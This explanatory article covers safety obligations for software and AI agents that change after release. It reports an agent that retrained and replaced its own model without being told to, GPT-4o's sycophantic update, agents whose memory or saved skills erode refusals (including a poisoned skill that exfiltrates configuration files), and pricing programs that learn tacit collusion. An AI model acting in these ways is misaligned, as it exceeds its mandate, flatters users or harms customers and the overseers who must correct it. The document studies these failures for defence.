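# Safety obligations for deployed systems that adapt their behaviour after release

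## What counts as a deployed system that adapts?

A deployed system that adapts is software, or a machine controlled by software, whose behaviour keeps changing after release. Some rearrange their own components while they run, some learn from use, and others receive a new version from the maker every few days. Engineers have worked on such systems since the early 2000s, at first for data centres and business software. The category now includes medical devices that rely on machine learning, as well as AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software.

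Safety practice developed around products that do not change after release. Diemert and Weber (2022) note in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that engineers have historically treated the argument that a product is safe as a static document, completed before deployment. If the product then changes, the argument may no longer describe it, and the change may affect people who never chose the product. Safety obligations for adaptive systems are duties to examine such changes and their effects on people, organisations and other systems, whether or not they use the adaptive system.

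An adaptation is any change in a deployed system's behaviour that results from its own reconfiguration or learning, or from an update after release. Ordinary variation under a fixed rule does not count, such as a lift stopping at different floors for different buttons. The lift would adapt if its software learned the tenants' habits and the same button at the same hour began to produce a different journey. Adaptation also differs from autonomy. Diemert and Weber do not consider a delivery robot self-adaptive if it finds its own way through a city but has a single configuration and no means of adjusting it. They do consider an adaptive thermostat self-adaptive, although it has very little autonomy.

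### Three ways behaviour changes after release

Some systems change themselves by choosing a new arrangement of components, choosing new settings or retraining a learned model. Human teams have usually done the retraining, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open language model that examined its graded work and then edited its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen before rose by 6.6 points. The security company Irregular reports related experiments in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026). Researchers asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers, and the same language model powered both. The agent retrained that model and put the new version into service for the application and for future copies of itself, although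 nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Agents were more likely to propose retraining and replacing the model when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious repair in the application's code. A system's ability to change itself therefore depends on the whole installation as well as on the model inside it.

The more familiar case is an update that the maker sends out. Software organisations now release new versions in cycles that typically last from hours to a few weeks, according to *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022). An update can alter what a product does while leaving most of it unchanged. For example, the operator of an AI agent can replace only the underlying language model and keep the agent's instructions and stored notes. After such a swap, the operator might claim that the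 new model performs well, or that the agent still behaves as it did. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) treats these as separate claims. Tests of the new model alone can support the claim about performance but not the claim about behaviour, which requires a comparison between old and new.

Behaviour can also change while the code and the model stay as they were at release. Most agents run on models whose weights their operators don't change, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) calls it "deployment-time learning" when such an agent accumulates experience in an external memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured the effect on a simulated bank's customer service desk. The agent's weights stayed fixed, but after each conversation it wrote itself a short rule about what to do or avoid in that situation, which it could look up later.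 Its success rate on a single attempt rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure. Many agents can share the memory system, so a lesson from one conversation may change how another agent treats a different customer.

Memory can also shift behaviour in ways nobody wanted. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless personal facts about a user and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user's habit of skimming novels could lead an agent to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. With memories of this kind, the eight models tested changed between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5 to 12 per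 cent with neutral memories. This shows that an agent's actions can drift with no change to its model, but the rates do not estimate how often that happens in everyday use, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced a strong effect.

Changes that arise from interaction between components are the hardest to classify. When many components respond to one another, the whole system may start to behave in ways that none of them would alone, such as swinging back and forth between two states. This is usually called emergent behaviour, which means behaviour that arises from learning or from interacting parts and that nobody wrote into the design. Strictly speaking, nothing has adapted if no part has learned or reconfigured anything, but in practice an adaptation in one part often triggers the change. IBM's Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess warned in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*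 (2003) that tuning one large subsystem for performance can have unanticipated effects on the entire system.

Regulators have tended to judge whether a system adapts by whether its model changes. A locked model is a learned model whose parameters stay fixed in use until its maker releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, contrasts it in a glossary with a continual (or adaptive) learning model, which has a defined process for changing its own behaviour, so that the same input may give a different output before and after a change. An earlier FDA discussion paper noted the difficulty for a regulator, which is that the output may come to differ from the one the agency originally cleared. Checking whether the same input gives a different output is a good working test, but the result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.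 The models in the bank experiment would pass as locked, but the agents that customers deal with, which combine those models with memory, would not.

### The feedback loop and its two parts

Conventional software engineering has a standard model of a system that changes itself. Kephart and Chess proposed it because computing systems had grown too complex for people to configure by hand. In their design, each ordinary piece of hardware or software has an "autonomic manager" that monitors it and adjusts it in line with goals set by administrators. Engineers now usually call the hardware or software being adjusted the managed system, and the part that adjusts it the managing system. Weyns, in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), makes this split one of two defining principles. The other is that the system handles change and uncertainty with little or no human intervention.

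The managing system works in a loop of four steps, which Weyns illustrates with a service for patients at home. The managed system takes readings of a patient's vital signs, sends them for analysis, and can then change a dose, order a drug or raise an alarm. Several outside companies offer each of these services, at different prices and with different failure rates. The loop chooses among them:

- **Monitor:** it collects current failure rates and costs.
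- **Analyse:** it checks them against the goals, which are to keep the average failure rate under a threshold and the cost as low as possible, and works out which other combinations of suppliers are available.
- **Plan:** it selects the best combination and the steps needed to reach it.
- **Execute:** it makes the switch, waiting until the outgoing supplier has no request in progress.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge, a store of models and data about the system, its environment and its goals. The loop is commonly called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge". If the managing system finds no acceptable configuration in the time available, it can fall back on a safe mode or hand the decision to a human operator.

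This separation makes later scrutiny easier. In Fraunhofer's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), the safety engineer Mario Trapp observes that many products already adapt, but the conditions that control this are scattered across their code, so finding out which configurations are possible takes laborious reverse engineering. For safety-relevant systems, he recommends a restricted form of adaptation in which engineers define the permitted modes and parameters in advance, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance, and the managing system chooses only among those. An outer loop reports failed adaptations to the engineers, who revise the goals and the managing system.

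It matters for safety that the goals in the loop concern qualities of the managed system, such as its cost, speed or failure rate. The system senses and acts on its environment, but the environment's welfare counts only if somebody makes it a goal. The division between the managing and managed systems is also less clear in AI agents. In Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment, the agent that served the customer also wrote the lesson afterwards. Kephart and Chess foresaw that this division might one day become merely conceptual, or vanish.

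### A web server that assembles itself

In *Losing Control* (2016), Porter and Rodrigues Filho pushed self-adaptation close to its limit. They built a web server, a program that sends out web pages on request, and left most of its design to the running software. Their framework starts from one main component, which accepts connections. It then searches the machine for every other component that could complete the server and works out all the valid combinations. The server can divide work among visitors in two ways. It can send a reply plain, with one of two kinds of compression, through one of six caches (stores of recently used files), or with both a cache and compression. That gives 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21 ways to reply and, with two ways to divide the work, 42 complete web servers.

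The learning module starts with no information about what any of these components do. It receives a measure of response time, a flag indicating that lower is better, and a record of the type and size of incoming requests. It runs each of the 42 configurations on the live server for ten seconds, 420 seconds in all, and stores the one that performed best as its rule for that kind of traffic. If the traffic then looks different for thirty seconds, the module applies its stored rule for the new pattern, or tests all the configurations again if it has none.

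No single design was fastest for every kind of request. When clients repeatedly requested the same small text file, a cache without compression gave faster replies than a cache with it, and the order reversed for image files. For a stream of many different files, these two designs were the slowest of the four compared. The server found suitable configurations without human help, and it did not need to search again when text requests returned after a period of image requests. Response times spiked while it was learning, because it had to try out poor configurations. The clients in these trials were test machines, but in ordinary service they would have been people waiting for a page.

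The server learns to improve only its response time. Unit tests can check that it still works as a web server, but Porter and Rodrigues Filho place the definition of goals outside their scope, and nothing in the set-up measures effects on anyone else, including the memory left for other programs on the same machine and the electricity used. A configuration that gained a few milliseconds by using more memory or electricity would count as an improvement. An engineer might not notice, since the approach deliberately gives up detailed human understanding: "we lose the ability to understand exactly how a given system works". The server's choices also change the conditions it learns from. A faster configuration handles more requests, which changes the apparent pattern of traffic and makes it harder to compare designs.

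A narrow objective is a reasonable choice for a research prototype that serves files, but it may not be for a machine that works near people.

### An illustration: the hospital delivery robot

Suppose that a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines, samples and linen between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. Its managed system steers, detects obstacles and brakes. Its managing system may change the robot's top speed, the distance it keeps from anyone moving ahead of it, and its route. The maker has given it one goal, to shorten the average delivery time.

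The managing system logs every trip, compares recent averages with earlier ones, selects new settings, and loads them while the robot is at its charging dock between deliveries. After some weeks, the robot may use a different corridor from the one its installers chose and travel faster.

The robot shares that corridor with patients practising on crutches, nurses pushing beds, porters, cleaners, visitors who do not know the building, and a second robot from another supplier. Few of them have ordered anything from the first robot, and they affect its average delivery time only by slowing it down.

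Self-tuning is only one way this robot can change. The maker may update the obstacle detector overnight. Even if their software and settings stay the same, the two robots may also start blocking and giving way to each other at the lift doors in a pattern that neither supplier designed.

### The obligation in one sentence

Whoever is responsible for a deployed system that adapts is obliged to assess how an adaptation may affect the people and systems around it, and to act on the result. This obligation has four parts: who owes it, what triggers it, whose interests the assessment covers, and what action must follow.

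In the example, the duty might fall on the maker, who chose the goal, or on the hospital, which put the robot in a shared corridor. Software may perform some of the checks, but that does not determine who is responsible for them.

An adaptation triggers the safety duty, but Diemert and Weber point out that the word "adaptation" is ambiguous. It can mean a kind of change a system can make, such as raising its top speed within a stated range, or one particular change, such as a single increase in that speed. They prefer the first sense and classify adaptations by their effect on safety. If the duty applies to kinds of change, the maker can do much of the work before release, whereas applying it to every instance might require hundreds of assessments a week for a robot that adapts often. Laws also set their own thresholds for which changes count.

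An impact assessment is a documented judgement of how a change in the system may affect the interests of those around it, made before the change takes effect or soon afterwards. If a hospital robot has tuned itself to a new speed, the assessment has to consider the patient on crutches as well as the ward waiting for its medicines. The required response depends on the finding. The hospital might let the robot keep its new speed, allow it only at night, restore the old limit, or suspend the self-tuning until the maker has changed the goal.

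## Does a system that was safe at release stay safe as it changes?

A hospital's delivery robot may need reassessment after it adapts, even if it passed its safety tests before it arrived, because those tests examined particular software with particular settings. Approval rests on evidence about one version of a system, and an adaptation produces another version. The earlier evidence applies to the new version only if there is some reason to think it does. That reason could be a fresh test, a proof that changes of this kind cannot affect the safety property in question, or the fact that the original tests covered every setting the system can reach.

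In the hospital illustration, suppose the installers tested the robot's brakes at 1.0 metre per second and the robot has since tuned itself to 1.3. With the same braking force, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot now needs 69 per cent more room to stop (1.3² = 1.69). It may still be safe if the installers left a wide margin, but somebody has to check. If they had tested every speed up to 1.5 metres per second, their result would still apply. If the robot had changed only its route, the brake test would still apply, but any judgement about who uses the corridor would not.

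A mathematical proof of safety can also stop applying when a system changes. The computer scientist Diana Spears gives an example in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*. Engineers may prove that a robot's plan keeps it a minimum distance from another robot. If the robot later learns to go to location 6 instead of location 4, the proof applies to a plan that the robot no longer follows. Spears proved that some kinds of learning preserve some kinds of property, so those properties do not need to be checked again. Her results for other combinations were negative.

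On this argument, anyone who wants to keep relying on the old approval has to show that the adapted system is still safe, though it remains an open question whether the system is dangerous. How much proof to require should depend on how often adaptation does damage, and the evidence on that is uneven.

### The X-15-3 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Each of the three aircraft had an automatic system to steady it in flight. In two of them, the pilot could select how strongly that system reacted. In the third, the X-15-3, a controller called the MH-96 set this automatically.

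The strength of this reaction, called the gain, determines how far a control surface moves for each degree per second of difference between the aircraft's rotation rate and the rate the pilot wants. No single gain works in both dense and very thin air. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain has to be high, but in dense air the same gain makes each correction overshoot and the aircraft starts to oscillate. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate at the edge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. The part that set the gain would now be called a managing system.

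The X-15's first seven flights with the MH-96 controller, beginning in December 1961, served as acceptance tests, and the controller met all its performance specifications. Flying also showed that a large command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation the MH-96 used to set its gain. The gain then rose past the safe level, and the control surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as they could move. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, saturation in one could take away control of the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

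Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight on 15 November 1967, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. Ground control acknowledged them and kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. After three revolutions, it came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces to their limits. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

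Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to several failures. The arcing probe set it off, and managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They attribute the final stage to the MH-96 controller, whose oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation.

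Adaptation was therefore one of several causes, and it came late in the sequence, but the case still fits the argument closely. The acceptance tests supported the rule for setting the gain only in the conditions the test flights had covered, and nobody had planned to fly a dive straight out of a high-altitude spin. The probe was also a recent change, operating for the first time on a high-altitude flight. Nobody had tested it properly because it seemed to have little to do with the flight controls.

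Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later used a computer simulation of the X-15 and its MH-96 controller to test whether a better adaptive controller could have saved the aircraft. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and dived, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed its manoeuvre despite the same failure. The newer controller calculates how much of the aircraft's error arises because a control surface has reached the limit of its movement, and excludes that part when it adjusts itself.

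The reanalysis has limits. It relied on a transcript of the radio traffic without recorded flight data, and the 80 per cent loss was an assumption. Its simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. It also concludes that modern controllers would have brought the aircraft safely through every flight of the programme, but one simulated failure cannot establish that. Still, the result gives good reason to blame the MH-96's particular way of adapting rather than adaptation in general.

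### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing every new version of a system can still miss harmful changes. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o before releasing it in April 2025, but withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged users' anger and rash decisions, which raised concerns about mental health.

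OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the handling of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

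The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

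The user trial was a particularly weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had just trained the model on. An update that had learned to please people would likely do well in such a trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account that followed, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and try some updates with volunteers first. Behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a release, even if the only evidence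 was testers' impressions. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, with their known limitations.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. The explanation of the cause is tentative. The account of the tests is more dependable, since OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its own testers. That account shows that a new version can pass a substantial set of tests and still be worse in a way none of them measured.

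### Experiments on agents that change themselves

Experiments on AI agents give a better idea than single incidents of how often adaptation weakens safety, because researchers can give an agent the same test before and after it changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic early study, examines changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). It uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and harmful results.

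Tests of changes to the model used systems that generate their own training material. In one of these, Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model tested became less safe after self-training, and safety declined gradually in two models followed through 200 training steps. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

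Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on a chosen set of examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that it could weaken a model's safeguards even when people had selected harmless examples. Shao and colleagues also saw safety fall when the model produced its own examples, although these contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

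Memory could have a similar effect without any training. A coding agent worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes available, it refused 54.4 per cent and produced harmful code for 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent.

In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often harmed the customer or the business by copying whatever had earned good ratings before. None did so without the records. One simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, and a safety check near the end of that period would have found nothing wrong. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began giving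 refunds too freely.

The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered coding problems in a single step. Over 20 rounds, an optimising program searched for a workflow that solved more of them, and the one it selected wrote three answers and combined them. The new workflow looked harmless, but the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

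To test how agents handle tools, Shao and colleagues gave them an ordinary task that might lead them to write a small program, and then a similar task in which security mattered. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5 per cent of the time on average, either because the program was flawed or because they used a sound one carelessly. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious model refused to adopt the software only 7.28 per cent of the time. These figures show that agents are poor judges of tools, but unlike the memory and workflow results, they do not measure a decline from an earlier, safer state.

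Simple instructions helped in every case the researchers tried, but never solved the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. A warning to check outside software for safety raised the best model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.28 to 69 per cent, but that model still accepted almost a third of them.

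Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory more rigorously in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of those requests than they had before gaining this experience, although their weights had not changed. To check whether any long addition to a model's instructions would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra description of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that five of the models carried out.

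| Model | Before | With stored experience | With text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience evidently caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that records of successfully completed tasks teach an agent how to proceed but contain almost nothing about when to stop. Some of the rise has a less troubling explanation. In the household tests, experience sometimes taught the agent to format its commands correctly, so it could carry out a harmful request it had previously tried and failed to complete. This accounted for 38.9 per cent of the newly unsafe cases with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In those cases the agent had become more competent but no less cautious, though the people affected by its actions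 would still be worse off.

Adding records of refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective remedy for agents that save procedures, called skills, for reuse. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard method. Much later, a harmless request for the standard set-up makes the agent send the files again.

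The SafeEvolve study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed malicious and ordinary tasks, erasing everything between tasks except the saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into a new session that contained only harmless requests. SafeEvolve, the remedy the study proposes, inspects each skill when the agent writes it, deletes unsafe passages, and retires skills that later prove harmful. On one of the agents, this cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. It also made the agent less useful in those sessions, and a variant designed to preserve useful steps was slightly less safe. The experiment shows that inspecting each change as it happens can remove most of the harm. It does not replicate the finding that harmless experience is enough to weaken safety, because an attacker supplied the malicious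 tasks.

These results point in the same direction across research groups, models and methods, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage. The percentages apply to laboratory tasks, and most come from models that newer ones have since replaced. *SEABench* (2026) also criticises the earlier work for relying on existing safety tests, which do not capture how an agent changes over a long period, and proposes a benchmark designed to do so.

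### The case for letting systems adapt

Locking a system so that it cannot change after release does not ensure that it stays safe, because safety evidence describes a system in particular surroundings, and those change too. For example, a locked model might estimate hospital patients' risk of infection from their records. A new treatment or a different mix of patients can alter the relation between the records and the outcome, and the model's estimates may become wrong even though its code is the same. The argument against relying on old evidence therefore applies equally to a locked system whose surroundings have changed.

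In the position paper *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) argue that designers cannot feasibly define suitable behaviour in advance for every change in a system's environment, and that doing so is impossible for changes nobody has foreseen. When such a change occurs, a system that cannot adapt must wait for a person to notice and intervene. However, they warn that a system that learns new behaviour from scratch while running can perform worse, and they want researchers to work out how to build ethical rules into such systems before the systems become fully autonomous.

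NASA flew both adaptive and non-adaptive versions of the X-15 aircraft, which allows a comparison. Pilots rated their handling about equally in most phases of flight. The adaptive aircraft, the X-15-3, was better during re-entry into the atmosphere, when conditions changed most. Its high gain damped out most of the swaying before the air thickened. The fixed-gain system usually left some swaying, which a pilot could easily make worse by trying to correct it by hand. NASA judged the X-15-3 superior to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

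The programme's one fatal accident does not overturn that judgement. The X-15 made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96, so a fatal accident on a random flight would have had about a one in three chance of involving the adaptive aircraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, no other accident had killed crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA did not abandon adaptive control after the accident. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller, planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket, that uses concepts from the X-15.

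Robots wear out, which gives them a further reason to adapt. A robot uses an internal model of its body to predict how it will move. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that an outdated or corrupted body model can undermine every other safety mechanism, since a check run in simulation is only as reliable as the model behind it. If the robot is forbidden to update its body model, the model will go out of date, but a bad update could corrupt it. Freezing a system also preserves any fault it had at release. OpenAI could end the sycophancy episode in days because it could change the model again.

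A ban on adaptation therefore replaces one duty of assessment with another, because somebody has to keep checking whether the unchanged system still suits its surroundings. Suppose the managers in the hospital example freeze the robot's settings and later move the physiotherapy clinic onto its corridor. A speed that was acceptable among nurses and porters may be too fast among people who are learning to walk again. If the robot were still tuning itself, it could slow down there, but since its only goal is shorter deliveries, it would do so only if that saved time.

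## How can an adaptation that works as intended harm those around it?

A delivery robot that speeds past patients learning to walk is working as intended, because it is meeting its goal of shorter deliveries. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Products that never change cause externalities too, but adaptive systems add a difficulty because people react to what they do, and the systems then learn from those reactions.

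In the hospital illustration, patients on crutches might start to avoid the corridor when the robot is busiest. The robot's log would then show fewer obstructions and faster trips, which would give its managing system grounds to raise the speed again. The log would be accurate, but it would contain no record of the patients who had stopped practising there.

### Predictions that change what they predict

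The best-developed theory of this loop concerns predictions. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road fills up. Other predictions help to make themselves true. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

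Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2020. Most theory of machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whichever model is in use. In performative prediction the population depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with those settings is in use. The population has sensitivity ε if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

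distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between two populations is the smallest average shift in individual outcomes that would turn one population into the other. A sensitivity of zero means that people do not react to the model.

When a population shifts, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data, which shifts the population again. Repeated retraining is sure to settle if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how fast the slope of that curve can change when the data or the settings change. Above this threshold, retraining never settles in some cases. When it does settle, the result is a "performatively stable" model, which best fits the data its own use produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged.

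A problem can go unnoticed when retraining is stable. Suppose the hospital robot forecasts how many minutes it will wait at a ward before a nurse unloads it, and shows the forecast on a screen. Nurses who see a long forecast finish something else first, so the actual wait averages 10 + e × forecast. The software starts with a forecast of 0 and after each round sets the next forecast to the average wait just observed. The sensitivity is e, and γ and β are equal under squared error, so retraining converges if e is below 1.

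| Round | Forecast (e = 0.5) | Actual wait | Error | Forecast (e = 1.2) | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 17.3 |

With e = 0.5, the error halves every round and the forecast settles at 20 minutes, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. An engineer monitoring the error would see steady improvement while patients ended up waiting twice as long for their medicines. With e = 1.2, the forecast, the wait and the error all grow without limit, so monitoring the error would reveal the problem only in this second case.

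A stable model need not be the most accurate one, since a different model might have produced a population that was easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the sensitivity lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, and retraining converges on the model with the greatest error when each model is judged on the population it creates. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when the model also learns from the data of earlier rounds, but in the hospital example it would still settle at 20 minutes.

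Accuracy is the wrong measure of how a system affects people. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, and that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. An assessment of the forecasting screen would have to measure the wait itself and compare it with the wait on wards without a screen.

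People have to suspect a feedback loop before they can measure it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that practitioners rate a model on how strongly it could change its environment and how severe those changes would be. Dam, Ghose and colleagues, in *Understanding Responsible Computing Via Project Management for Sustainability*, recommend a technique from the social sciences in which the people involved draw a shared map of causes and effects, including feedback loops. A nurse would probably think of the unloading delay sooner than the robot's engineers. However, the map records only what the participants believe, and Dam and colleagues consider the methods for turning such maps into quantitative models to be at an early stage.

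### Software that learns to set prices

Shops and petrol stations increasingly leave their prices to software that learns from sales and competitors' prices, so the programs adapt to one another. The best-known simulation, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had two competing sellers each use a simple learning program to choose among 15 prices in every period. Each program kept a table of 3,375 entries (15 × 15 × 15), which estimated the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. After each period, it moved one entry part of the way towards the profit it had just earned plus the discounted value of its best next move. It chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on the table.

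The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, normally until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and measured the result as

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs had learned to make undercutting unprofitable. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave little weight to future profits.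 These results are good evidence that retaliation kept prices high and that the programs had not simply failed to learn.

A check on either program alone would have found almost nothing to correct. Responding better to its rival would have raised a program's earnings by no more than about 1.2 per cent, on average, at any setting. The customers bore the cost, and neither program's calculations included their losses.

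*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the study looked for abrupt changes in how often a station altered its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes dated from the summer of 2017.

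Stations that buy such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the software's effect from how widely each brand's stations had adopted it, assuming that head offices encourage and subsidise adoption. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), give the figures in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by roughly 15 per cent. The published study finds an increase only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. Adopters in these markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

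Even a cautious owner who tested the software at one station in a small market would have seen no effect on the market's margins while rivals still set prices by hand. The effect appeared only when the rivals adopted too, which no single owner controlled. Detecting it would have required margins across the whole local market and a count of the competitors using similar software. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. They also raise the possibility of testing programs in simulated markets beforehand and flagging any that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high. Competition law gives sellers little reason to check for the effect themselves, because in most jurisdictions it does not prohibit high prices that arise without agreement or communication.

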